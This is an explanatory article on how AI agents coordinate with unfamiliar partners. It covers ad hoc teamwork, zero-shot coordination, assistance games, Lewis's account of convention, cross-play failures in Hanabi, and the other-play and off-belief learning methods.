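# How AI agents can help people they have never coordinated with

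## What it means to help without prior agreement

Cooperation without prior coordination is the problem of building an artificial agent that works well with a partner it has never met, without first agreeing on roles, signals or a plan. The partner may be a robot from another manufacturer, an old program that nobody can rewrite, or a person. Two areas of research address this problem. Work on ad hoc teamwork and zero-shot coordination, much of it in multi-agent reinforcement learning (where several agents learn by trial and reward), deals with partners whose behaviour is unfamiliar. Work on assistance games, which grew out of the effort to align AI systems with human values, focuses on unfamiliar goals instead.

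Suppose a household robot comes into a kitchen to help a stranger who is already cooking. A pot of water is on the hob, with onions and a block of cheese beside it. The robot lacks three pieces of information. It does not know how the stranger acts, such as how fast they work, how tidy they are, and how quickly they step aside when someone needs the sink. It does not know which conventions they follow, such as whether dirty knives go to the left or right of the sink. A convention is a regularity that solves a coordination problem, where a different regularity could have worked as well. The robot also does not know what the stranger wants to make.

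These gaps call for different remedies. The robot can learn that someone is slow by watching them for ten minutes. It can't work out where the knives go by reasoning, since either side would do, and it may find out only by putting one in the wrong place. The stranger knows what the dish is and can deliberately reveal it.

### One game, one reward

The frameworks share a mathematical core: a game in which the players receive the same reward and each may see only part of the situation. Its technical name is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, and Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, give a full definition. With two players it runs like this. At step t the world is in a state sₜ. Each player receives an observation and picks an action. The state and the pair of actions aₜ together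 determine a reward R(sₜ, aₜ), which goes to both players, and the probabilities of the next state. A policy πᵢ is a rule that gives player i a probability for each possible action after any history of that player's own observations and actions. The expected return of two policies is

J(π₁, π₂) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

where E averages over all the chance in the game and in the policies, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

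A developer who runs the same training program twice gets two pairs of agents, (A₁, A₂) from run A and (B₁, B₂) from run B. The self-play score, J(A₁, A₂), measures how well agents do with the partner they trained with. The cross-play score, J(A₁, B₂), measures how well they do with a partner from the other run. When the cross-play score is far below the self-play score, the agents have learned habits that work only within their own pair. This happens often enough to have started a field of research. A best response to a fixed partner π₂ is the policy π₁ that maximises J(π₁, π₂). If the partner could be any of several, each with probability pₖ, the best response maximises the weighted average return, Σ pₖ J(π₁, π₂ᵏ).

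### Ad hoc teamwork

*The Collaboration Gap* (2025), a paper on cooperation between language-model agents, traces ad hoc teamwork to work by Bowling and McCracken in 2005. Stone, Kaminka and colleagues gave the problem its present form in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (2010). They start with a bicycle accident in a park in a foreign country. Several bystanders run to help, and they all want the same outcome. Somebody should call an ambulance, check the victim's breathing and look for a doctor, but nobody knows who has a phone or who has learned first aid, and they have no common language. Stone and colleagues challenged AI researchers to build an agent that could "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" in settings like this one, where every member has something to contribute. They worried that robots and software would stay in use long after anyone could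 easily change them, as old COBOL programs had before the year 2000, so newer agents would have to adapt to them.

They also specified a test. To compare two candidates, a₀ and a₁, the tester needs a domain D of tasks, a pool A of possible teammates, and a score s(B, d) for how well a team B does on a task d. Every agent in the pool has to be competent, meaning that for each task some team that includes it reaches a minimum expected score. The tester then repeats four steps:

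1. Draw a task d from D.
2. Draw from A a team B of at least two agents whose expected score on d reaches the minimum.
3. Remove one member of the team at random.
4. Put a₀ in the vacant place and add the resulting score to its total. Do the same for a₁.

The candidate with the larger total is the better ad hoc teammate for that domain and that pool. The candidates may know the domain D and the pool A beforehand, but not which teammates they will face in a given round. A candidate can beat its rival with a pool of student-written programs and lose to it with a pool of cooks, and the procedure doesn't specify who belongs in A. Summing the scores is also a troubling way to judge an agent meant to help people, because a candidate that does very well with most partners and very badly with a few can still have the larger total.

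Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, later drew three assumptions out of the challenge.

The first is that the agents have no prior coordination, meaning they cannot fix roles in advance or train together. The newcomer may still have heard something about its teammates from an expert who has worked with them, or may have learned general rules from past games.

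The newcomer also has no control over its teammates. It cannot rewrite their policies or their ways of communicating, though it may influence what they do. *Teaching and Leading an Ad Hoc Teammate* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2013) says an agent must adapt to its teammates "as they are, not as they should be", and works out how much influence can achieve in the simplest case, where the teammate's behaviour is fixed and the newcomer knows it. In the paper's example, two agents have settled on a pair of actions with a payoff of 25 a round, although another pair would give 40. The older agent always plays whatever would have been best against the newcomer's previous move. If the newcomer switches straight to its half of the better pair, the payoff is 0 in the next round and 40 in every later one. If it plays a middle action first, the payoffs are 10, then 33, then 40 from there on. Counting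 the opening round at 25, the direct switch loses 55 compared with a steady 40, and the detour loses 52, so the newcomer should take the detour.

The remaining assumption is that all agents are collaborative, meaning that they share a common objective. They may also have private objectives, as long as these do not conflict with the shared one. For example, one footballer's contract may pay a bonus for goals while a teammate's pays one for assists.

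Mirsky and colleagues divide the newcomer's work into four subtasks: representing what it knows about the environment and possible teammates, modelling its actual teammates, choosing actions based on that model, and adapting to new information. In the kitchen, these would be having general ideas about how people cook, guessing what sort of cook this stranger is, deciding to start on the washing-up, and changing plan when the stranger takes the sponge away. Much of the literature handles only some of the four. The difficulty also depends on whether agents can see the whole scene, whether teammates come and go, whether those teammates are also learning, and whether there is a communication channel with a protocol the newcomer knows or has to learn. Mirsky and colleagues distinguish this problem from ordinary multi-agent reinforcement learning, where the designer trains every member of the team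 jointly. They also note its closeness to research on human–robot interaction, where joint training with the eventual human partner is often impossible.

### Zero-shot coordination

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, shifted the question from the agent to the method that produces it. Several firms might build self-driving cars separately, for traffic situations nobody can list in advance. They cannot coordinate on what their cars learn, but they can agree on a general learning rule, and the problem is which rule to choose. In the version Treutlein and colleagues describe, each player trains a whole team with the recommended algorithm, keeps one agent, and has it play a single episode with the agents the other players kept. The score those agents achieve together, called the cross-play score, measures how well the algorithm works.

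A toy game shows the difference from ad hoc teamwork, because the best choice in it depends on the kind of partner. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn something only if they pull the same one. Nine levers pay 1, and one pays 0.9. Agents from separate self-play runs will each have settled on a lever that pays 1, but a new teammate can't tell which. These agents never pull the 0.9 lever, so the best an ad hoc teammate can do is pick one of the other nine and earn about 0.11 on average. If both players were instead trained with a method designed for meeting strangers, each can reason that only the 0.9 lever stands out, so both pull it and earn 0.9.

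Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents always receive identical rewards. Under Hu and colleagues' definition, by contrast, agents get no time to learn about a partner during play, and need to cooperate only with partners that were also trained to work with strangers. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) notes that researchers first required the unseen partners to come from the same algorithm, then admitted partners from other methods, and then people. This brings the problem closer to the one Stone and colleagues posed. The narrow definition is still worth keeping in mind because it leaves out people, who have not been through any such training.

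### Assistance games

In both frameworks so far the agents usually know what counts as success. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, took that knowledge away from one of them. Their game, which most authors now call an assistance game, has two players, a human H and a robot R, and consists of

M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

S is the set of world states, Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot, and T gives the probabilities of the next state. Θ is the set of possible goal parameters. The reward R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) depends on the state, both actions and this game's goal parameter θ. R on its own denotes the reward, while the superscript R denotes the robot. P₀ is a probability distribution over starting states and goals, and γ is the discount factor. The game starts with a state and a θ drawn from P₀,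 and only the human sees θ. From then on, both players act, see each other's actions and receive the same reward.

θ can be anything that fixes what the human wants. In the kitchen it would stand for the dish, the number of guests, and how the stranger feels about garlic. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, use the block-by-block plan of a house in the video game Minecraft, which gives about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, where earlier studies had made do with ten or so. Since the robot's reward is the human's reward, it gains by finding θ out, and the human gains by showing it. An earlier model by Fern and colleagues treated the human as part of the environment, which leaves no room for this incentive to teach.

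The definition does not make it obvious what the robot and the human are supposed to know about each other. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, state the usual convention that both players know P₀. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compute an optimal pair of policies, which they describe as the best the two players can do if they coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. They add that a real system would have to cope with coordination problems and with uncertainty about the other player's strategy. If several pairs are equally good, the human may follow one while the robot follows another. They left these problems to future work.

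| | The goal | How the partner acts | Conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hoc teamwork | Usually known | Unknown | Unknown, possibly arbitrary |
| Zero-shot coordination | Known | Partner comes from a comparable training method; details unknown | None agreed beforehand |
| Assistance game | Unknown to the machine, which knows the odds of each | Usually known, as a fixed model or as half of an optimal pair | Usually taken as settled |
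| Assistant with a new person | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### The missing combination

The last row describes the situation of any actual assistant, and little of the research addresses all of it. In work on ad hoc teamwork, Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) observe in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* that the vast majority of studies give every agent the same reward function, although the definition permits different ones. In their own experiments, agents gather fruit, some want apples and others oranges, and the newcomer has to judge whether cooperation is worthwhile at all. Even there, each teammate displays a noisy cue to its goals. In work on assistance, Laidlaw and colleagues train their assistant as a best response to a fixed model of the human, and they acknowledge that an assistant that misreads how humans communicate could do badly with real ones.

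It would be convenient if one could solve the halves separately and bolt them together. The arithmetic of inference gets in the way. A robot that sees the human take action a in state s updates its belief b about the goal by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × πᴴ(a | s, θ)

The last factor is the human's policy, the probability that this person would take this action if they wanted θ. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac point out that the update therefore depends on the human's entire policy, not just the action. Suppose soup and a pasta bake are equally likely, and the stranger first picks up an onion. A cook who follows the recipe line by line might do that nine times in ten when making soup and once in ten when making the bake, so the robot should be 90% sure of soup. A cook who likes to chop everything first might start with the onion eight times in ten for either dish, so the robot would learn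 nothing about which one they were making. If the robot considers the two kinds of cook equally likely, it should be about 65% sure of soup. If it assumes the wrong habits, it can become confident about the wrong dish and start helping with that one.

There are exceptions to the division of labour. Some planners for advising people keep beliefs about a person's biases alongside beliefs about their reward. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, go further and begin with no shared language. In each round the human sees a new θ and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both receive the reward, so the meaning of the human's actions has to emerge over many rounds. They prove that the pair's average reward can approach at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of what the best pair of fixed policies would have earned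 in hindsight. The assistant may use any of a broad class of learning algorithms, but the human must run a prescribed procedure that works out a plan for both players and then carries out the human half. The assistant starts out knowing nothing about its partner, but the proof requires the partner to follow instructions that people cooking at a stove have not received.

Whether all this matters for AI alignment depends partly on an argument that Rohin Shah made in 2019, when he was a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. CHAI's notice *Rohin Shah and Micah Carroll Publish "Collaborating with Humans Requires Understanding Them"* (2019) reports an article on experiments with a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked, in which even a naive model of human players helped an agent work with them. Shah argued, roughly, that research on assistance games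 mostly studied how to learn preferences, but an assistant also has to coordinate, because knowing what someone wants is not much use if it keeps getting in their way. He thought that learning both at once with deep reinforcement learning was too hard except in simple environments, but that researchers could make progress on coordination separately by giving the agent the true reward, as the Overcooked experiments did. He concluded that such work would be necessary if assistance games were to be the route to alignment.

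He hedged this conclusion and called his reasons rationalisations after the fact. His main doubt was whether assistance games were the right approach at all. He thought they were reasonably likely to prove useful, but that they might not address inner alignment, the problem of whether a trained system actually pursues the objective its designers trained it on. In later comments he still thought the framework was good and most objections to it were poor, but he doubted that it fit scaled-up deep learning. Training constrains what a network does on the training inputs. Many different learned programs would behave identically on those inputs, and only some of them would remain uncertain about what people want.

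Shah's pessimism about scaling assistance games is now out of date. Laidlaw and colleagues got deep reinforcement learning to work in a large assistance game, with goals that the assistant had never seen in training. They held the model of the human fixed while the assistant learned, so their work still separates the two problems as Shah did. Shah also thought it was probably worth knowing how an AI system should work with an agent unlike itself, whatever the route to alignment, so his case for studying coordination does not depend on assistance games. He admitted that he had only a broad intuition to support this view.

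## How conventions form and why they fail with strangers

The philosopher David Lewis defined convention in 1969, and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as arguably still the received view in philosophy. Lewis started from coordination problems, in which people all gain by fitting their actions together and can do so in several ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to have dinner together but have not agreed on a restaurant. They like Luigi's and Fabio's equally. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they go to the same place and 0 if they don't.

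On Lewis's definition, a regularity R in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a convention when five things are true:

1. Everyone follows R.
2. Everyone expects the others to follow it.
3. Everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way.
4. As long as all the others follow R, or all but one, everyone wants the whole group to follow it.
5. Some other regularity R′, incompatible with R, would have had the same backing if people had followed that one instead.

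These facts must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

A convention sustains itself because nobody gains by breaking it alone, for example by driving on the left when everyone else drives on the right. It is also arbitrary, since a different one would also have worked, so a newcomer can't deduce which convention a group follows.

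Philosophers have attacked almost every part of the definition, and two of their objections matter for machines. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people whose religion teaches that theirs is the only possible language. He argued that their language is still conventional, so people can follow a convention without knowing that an alternative exists. By the same reasoning, a neural network could follow a convention, even though it may have no beliefs about alternatives. Cailin O'Connor has argued that arbitrariness comes in degrees, depending on how likely each solution was to emerge. If she is right, a newcomer can guess some conventions much better than others.

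### How self-play settles on one

Hu and colleagues' lever game, with its nine levers that pay 1 and one that pays 0.9, shows a convention forming by accident.

Untrained agents pull levers roughly at random. A lever's expected payoff is what it pays times the probability that the partner pulls it too, so at first each 1-point lever is worth about 0.1 and the 0.9-point lever about 0.09. Random starting values break the tie between the 1-point levers. Suppose one agent happens to pull lever 4 with probability 0.12. That lever is worth 0.12 to the partner, more than any other, so training makes the partner pull it more often. Lever 4 then becomes worth more to the first agent, which also learns to pull it more often. Before long both agents pull lever 4 every time and earn 1 point.

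Another run, with different random numbers, ends at lever 7. If training is equally likely to settle on any of the nine 1-point levers, agents from two separate runs match one time in nine, for an expected payoff of about 0.11. Hu and colleagues repeated the training with 30 random seeds, and the self-play agents earned the full point with their own partners but could not coordinate with agents from other runs. The 0.9 lever would have suited strangers, but self-play trains each pair to maximize its joint score, and a pair can always score higher by agreeing on a 1-point lever.

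### A floor in competition, a ceiling in cooperation

Self-play has produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker, and those programs also play well against strangers. They can do so because the two-player forms of these games are zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality* (2026) cites John von Neumann's 1928 proof that every finite two-player zero-sum game has strategies that guarantee the best possible worst case. These strategies are interchangeable and all give the same value. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move with probability one third earns zero on average against any opponent.

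The difference from cooperation is the direction of one inequality. Let J be player 1's expected return, and suppose self-play has ended at an equilibrium (π₁\*, π₂\*), a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Suppose a stranger with some other policy π₂ then replaces player 2.

- Zero-sum game: J(π₁\*, π₂) ≥ J(π₁\*, π₂\*)
- Cooperative game: J(π₁\*, π₂) ≤ J(π₁\*, π₂\*)

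In the zero-sum game, the training opponent was already doing as much damage as it could, so the agent will score at least as well against a stranger as it did in self-play. In the cooperative game, the training partner was already helping as much as it could, so the team will score no better with a stranger, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't limit how much worse it can score.

This contrast is the main argument of *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), the Overcooked paper on which Shah worked. In any game, a human is unlike anything a self-play agent met in training. In a competitive game, the agent should still have moved towards a minimax policy, which maximises its worst-case return and so guarantees at least that return against any opponent. In a cooperative game, the agent has learned to rely on a partner that is optimal or similar to itself,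 and it can end up with a protocol that people neither understand nor use.

The guarantee is a little weaker in practice than in theory. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), experiments suggest that self-play with search reaches the minimax value, but no theorem proves that training always does. Some other methods have such a proof, but their guarantee weakens when a neural network has to approximate the strategy.

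*How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) points out that outside zero-sum games, two players following different equilibria can both get less than their security level, the amount each could have guaranteed alone. In the lever game, for example, a player who spreads its pulls over all ten levers, slightly favouring the 0.9 one, can guarantee an expected payoff of about 0.099 whatever its partner does, while two self-play agents committed to different levers get nothing.

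### Hanabi

Researchers study conventions mostly in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed it as a benchmark in *The Hanabi Challenge*. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, from 1 to 5, and scores a point for every card it places, so a perfect score is 25.

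On each turn a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint, which costs one of the team's eight information tokens. The player names a colour or a rank and points out all the cards in a partner's hand that match it.
- Discard a card, which recovers a token.
- Play a card. If it doesn't fit on a stack, the team loses one of its three lives.

Losing the third life ends the game, and under the published rules the score is then zero. Two players can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to specify the colour and rank of every card they need, so they have to get more out of a hint than its literal content. Even beginners who are told that one card is red will often play it without knowing its rank, because they assume their partner had no other reason to mention it.

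Experienced players go further with a move called the finesse. Suppose Ann tells Carl that he holds a 2. It is a red 2, and nobody has played the red 1, but Carl has reason to think it is a white 2, which he could play. Bob sees that Carl is about to make a mistake and asks himself why Ann would set it up. He concludes that he must hold the red 1 himself, probably as his newest card. He plays that card without seeing it, Carl can then play his red 2, and Ann has used one token to get two cards played.

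Learning agents invent their own codes, which rarely work with a new partner. Bard and colleagues' best actor-critic agent averaged 22.7 points in two-player self-play, but teams that mixed agents from separate runs scored slightly above zero. Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with a stronger algorithm, using four network designs and three random seeds for each. The agents averaged 23.97 with their own partners and 2.52 with one another. One agent used a hint of a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while a partner from another run took it to mean "play your second".

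The size of the drop depends on how much the runs differ. A published self-play agent that Hu and colleagues selected for its cross-play score scored 23.99 with itself and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seed. A common network design may lead agents to similar codes, but this helps little when the partner comes from another laboratory or is a person.

The learning algorithm does not cause this failure either. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) ran counterfactual regret minimisation 30 times on a tiny version of Hanabi. This method provably approaches equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but the Hanabi runs produced different conventions, and agents that had learned different ones miscoordinated.

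### Measuring a convention

A fall in score when partners change shows that a convention existed, but not what it was. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, found a more direct measure. For any card that a player puts down, one can calculate the exact probability p that it will fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. Over many plays,

convention gap = average p − actual failure rate

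Suppose hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to ranks 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 will fit. After ruling out the cards in view, the card could be any of eight, and only three of those fit (one red 2 and two blue 4s). The literal failure probability is therefore 5/8, or 62.5%. If players repeatedly play cards like this and fail far less often than that, they know something the hints did not literally contain.

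Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices carry no information beyond their literal content, and the player uses only what has happened in the game. In about two million simulated plays that met these conditions, the gap was −0.01 percentage points. But a positive gap is weaker evidence of a convention than the name suggests, because a partner who tends to point at playable cards also produces one. In a simulation, two simple rule-based programs reached 15.5 points that way.

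*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) used the measure to compare people with AI agents. The human data were 9,017 plays from 425 two-player games on hanab.live. The agents came from *Off-Belief Learning* (2021), whose method produces a series of agents at successive levels. The level 1 agent learns to interpret past actions only by their literal content, and each later level can infer more from them.

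| Players | Failures predicted from literal content | Actual failures | Convention gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |

The gap measures how far players go beyond the literal hints, not how well they play. People have the largest gap, with a 95% interval of 24.1 to 28.3, but they average 18.5 points a game, while level 5 averages 24.2.

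Beyond the literal hints, level 5 mostly follows one rule, that a colour hint means "play this card". Cards it plays straight after such a hint are expected to fail 41% of the time but fail only 0.8% of the time. These plays account for three quarters of level 5's total gap between expected and actual failures. People follow the same rule about as successfully, with a gap of 40.9 points compared with 40.3 for level 5. Across the conventions that people and agents share, the human pattern is not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2.

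People stand out in their use of hints that point to one card but mean another. When a partner's colour hint had touched a different card from the one played, the human gap was 61.3 points, against 13.7 for level 5. For rank hints, the gaps were 41.1 and 10.3. The clearest case is the two-player relative of the finesse, in which someone plays a card that no hint has touched, immediately after a colour hint to another card. Based on the hints' literal content, these plays should fail 69.6% of the time, but people failed only 5.7% of the time. There were only 193 such plays, but a second set of 1,858 games, from the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), shows the same excess. Those games come from the same website and exclude low scores, so they confirm the pattern for that community but not for Hanabi players in general.

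Level 5 rarely attempts such a play. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that its training may not allow for this kind of hint, because each level from 2 up interprets past actions as if the level below had taken them, and level 1 interprets them as if they were random.

They also measured how much conventions contribute to the score by forbidding level 5 certain plays and making it take its next-best action. When it could no longer play a card straight after a colour hint, its score fell by 2.0 points, from 24.1 to 22.1. Many of the blocked plays reappeared a turn later. When it could never play a card based on colour hints alone, its score fell by 5.8 points. In another test, Fukushima and Puphal blocked the eight kinds of play that contributed most to the gap. Blocking them all together lowered the score by 1.84 points, compared with a total of 0.77 when they were blocked one at a time. Conventions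 evidently substitute for one another, so losing one does a pair little harm, but losing many leaves it with fewer substitutes. The agents had no chance to retrain around the blocks, which probably exaggerates the losses, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment on people.

### The conventions people bring with them

The hanab.live community publishes and teaches the H-Group conventions, which cover how to signal a play, save a valuable card and finesse, so its players did not work all this out during games. Fukushima and Puphal therefore describe their results as measuring taught play. A family new to Hanabi would probably play differently.

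The teaching does explain how strangers manage to cooperate. Pairs who met only once in the data, and whose members rarely appeared in other games, still had a gap of 22.1 points, against 26.6 for pairs with five or more games together. Some of these pairs may have met in games outside the data, but a shared manual still seems to account for most of what one might have credited to practice as a pair. Level-1 agents from separate training runs also cooperate as strangers, but they do so by inferring almost nothing from each other's hints, and their gap is 1.2 points.

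The two approaches do not work well together. When Fukushima and Puphal paired level 5 with level 1, level 5 kept treating colour hints as instructions to play, although its partner did not mean them that way. Its failure rate on those plays rose from about 1% to 13%. The pair scored 19.3, less than the 21.1 that level 1 scores with a copy of itself.

People's results also depend on which program gives the hints. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,040 older games in which 228 people played with one of three programs. The human gap was 24.1 and 20.2 points with the two programs that chose hints by reasoning about what the person would do. It was 6.2 points with the third, which gave informative hints without such reasoning, and the difference remained among people who had played with both kinds. Across all three programs, people failed 84% of the time on cards that no hint had touched, while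 the literal content of the hints predicted 72%. They may have seen signals that weren't there, or the programs may have mostly pointed at playable cards, which would make an unmentioned card less likely to be playable than the literal content implied.

A newcomer who avoids arbitrary signals spares their partner this kind of confusion, but still misses what the partner is telling them. Fukushima and colleagues looked at every turn on which someone on hanab.live played a card, and asked what would have happened if the player had chosen the card that looked safest on the literal evidence. That card would have failed 15.6% of the time, three times as often as the card people chose. This estimates how much more often plays fail without the conventions, but because the comparison changes only one move at a time, it doesn't measure how a literal-minded partner would score over a whole game.

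Removing an agent's arbitrary habits is therefore only part of making it useful to people, who have habits of their own and expect others to know them. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* that the usual definition of zero-shot coordination overlooks settings where people agree on conventions without training together. They gave AI coding agents the basic H-Group conventions for Hanabi in plain language, and the resulting programs cooperated better with a bot that follows those conventions than earlier zero-shot methods did. The stranger in the kitchen probably hasn't written down their conventions as Hanabi players have, and may not realise that keeping the dirty knives to the left of the sink is one.

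## Training agents to avoid arbitrary conventions

If developers can't find out a stranger's conventions, they can at least train an agent not to invent its own. Two influential methods are other-play, which stops agents from relying on labels that a stranger would not share, and off-belief learning, which stops them from reading private meanings into a partner's past actions.

### Other-play

Hu and colleagues built other-play on the symmetries of a game. A symmetry φ renames the states, observations and actions without changing the transition probabilities, the rewards or what each player can observe. For example, if a robot is in a square room with its goal in the centre, mirroring the room and swapping "left" with "right" leaves the robot with the same problem. In the lever game, any reshuffling of the nine 1-point levers is a symmetry, but one that moves the 0.9-point lever is not, because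 it changes a reward.

Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂). Other-play maximises the average return over all the ways of renaming the partner's policy:

J_OP(π₁, π₂) = average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

Here φ(π₂) does whatever π₂ does, but under the new names. In practice the developer changes the training game and leaves the learning algorithm alone:

1. At the start of each episode, draw a random symmetry for each agent separately.
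2. Let each agent see the game, and act in it, through its own relabelling.
3. Give both agents the usual reward and update them as in self-play.

Suppose both agents favour lever 4. After the relabelling, each agent's "lever 4" could be any of the nine, so they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. The relabelling never changes the 0.9 lever, so two agents that both pull it earn 0.9 every time. Training therefore favours that lever, and in Hu and colleagues' experiment, agents from separate runs all pulled it. They also argued informally that a designer whose counterpart uses other-play can do no better than to use it too.

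In Hanabi, other-play used the reorderings of the five colours as symmetries. The twelve self-play agents had averaged 2.52 points with one another. When retrained with other-play, they averaged 15.32, and their average score with their own training partners fell by only 0.04. Training the network to also predict whether each of its cards is playable raised the cross-play average to 17.65 without other-play, and combining the two methods raised it to 22.07.

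Shuffling the colours during training prevents agents from learning conventions in which red and blue mean different things, but they can still learn conventions that treat all colours alike. For example, one of the trained agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

### Missing symmetries and unbroken ties

Other-play works only with the symmetries that the designer supplies. These are obvious in Hanabi, but in a kitchen they depend on the floor plan, and it is easy to miss one. In *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026) trained other-play agents that reached a cross-play score of 117 on a cooking task where an earlier team had reported 47. They attribute the gain to centring each agent's input on the agent itself instead of on the kitchen. With the old input, agents had built conventions around fixed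 positions, and shuffling the ingredients did not remove those conventions.

An agent can also learn symmetries from experience. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) looks for ways to relabel actions and observations that leave a policy's expected return unchanged, a wider class than the exact symmetries of the rules. Using this wider class in other-play improved coordination between strangers more than using the exact symmetries did. The search covers only one-to-one relabellings, and its success depends heavily on which trained policies it starts from.

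Other-play would still have a problem even with a complete list of symmetries. Hu and colleagues assume that the other-play objective has a single best solution, but Treutlein and colleagues constructed a game where it has two. In this game, two players each pull one of two levers in each of two rounds. They gain 1 point if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other pulled.

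In the first round, the players can only pick a lever at random, so they score 0 on average. If they happen to match, they can guarantee a point in the second round by both repeating their lever or both switching. If they don't match, they pick at random again. Both plans therefore average 0.5 in total, and other-play doesn't favor either. But when a repeater meets a switcher, every match in the first round leads to a mismatch in the second, and the pair averages −0.5. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that ties like this one, and not just imperfect training, explain the gap of about 8 points that remained in Hanabi between other-play agents' self-play and cross-play scores.

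Treutlein and colleagues proposed a shared tie-breaker. Every designer trains up to 32 policies with other-play, scores them with the same function and keeps the top one. In the experiments, the function was a neural network with random weights that everyone used. They proved that this method is optimal for the formal version of the problem, in which designers can agree on an algorithm but not on labels. They then objected that it moves the arbitrary convention from the agents to the designers, who must all share the same random network. They concluded that the formal problem did not capture the aim, and proposed that designers should share general ideas but no code, parameters or random seeds. They admitted that the line between an idea and a detail is vague, though people would probably call "repeat what worked" an idea.

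### Off-belief learning

The agents in Hanabi go wrong when they read meanings into a partner's actions that the partner did not intend. *Off-Belief Learning* controls these interpretations directly. The designer first picks a base policy π₀, usually one that acts at random. The agent then learns a policy π₁ by assuming that everyone has followed π₀ up to now and will follow π₁ from now on, even though these two assumptions are inconsistent.

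At each decision the agent has a history τ of what it has seen and done. It works out what the hidden parts of the game could be if π₀ had produced all past actions. Call that belief B. The value of an action a is then

Q(a | τ) = average over B of [ reward now + value of continuing with π₁ ]

and the agent gives higher-valued actions higher probability. Suppose a partner says that a card is green. A random player gives hints without regard to what would be useful, so the agent concludes only that the card is green. It still has a reason to give good hints itself, because it expects its partner to act sensibly on their literal content.

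In self-play, signals and their meanings develop together, so accidents can turn into private codes. Off-belief learning instead uses a policy, π₀, to fix the meanings beforehand. One can then calculate the value of each move, working back from the last to the first, and *Off-Belief Learning* proves that the result is unique. In theory, separate training runs therefore all find the same policy.

The level-1 policy ignores a lot of useful evidence, so the method trains further levels. Level 2 uses the level-1 policy as its base and interprets past actions as those of a partner who shares helpful facts. If that partner passes up a move that looked good, the level-2 agent infers that the partner knew a reason not to make it. Level 3 uses level 2 in the same way.

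The proof requires players to take turns. When two players move simultaneously and only once, there are no earlier moves to reinterpret, so off-belief learning becomes ordinary self-play. A designer can put the moves in order and hide the first from the second player, but this doesn't help in the lever game. The second player assumes the first move was random, which makes the 1-point levers look best, as they do at the start of self-play. The first player anticipates this, so both choose among the nine 1-point levers and earn about 0.11 points on average.

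### The Cat and Dog game

*Off-Belief Learning* tests the idea on a small game. Alice sees a pet that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, but a barrier hides it from Bob. Alice can turn on a light, leave it off, quit, or lose 5 points to remove the barrier. Bob can then quit and gain half a point, or guess which pet it is, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong. They share all points.

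| What Alice does | What Bob does | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Signals with the light, meaning agreed | Guesses | 10 |
| Signals with the light, meaning not agreed | Guesses | ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0 |
| Signals with the light, meaning not agreed | Quits | 0.5 |
| Quits | Has no move | 1 |
| Removes the barrier | Names the pet he sees | −5 + 10 = 5 |

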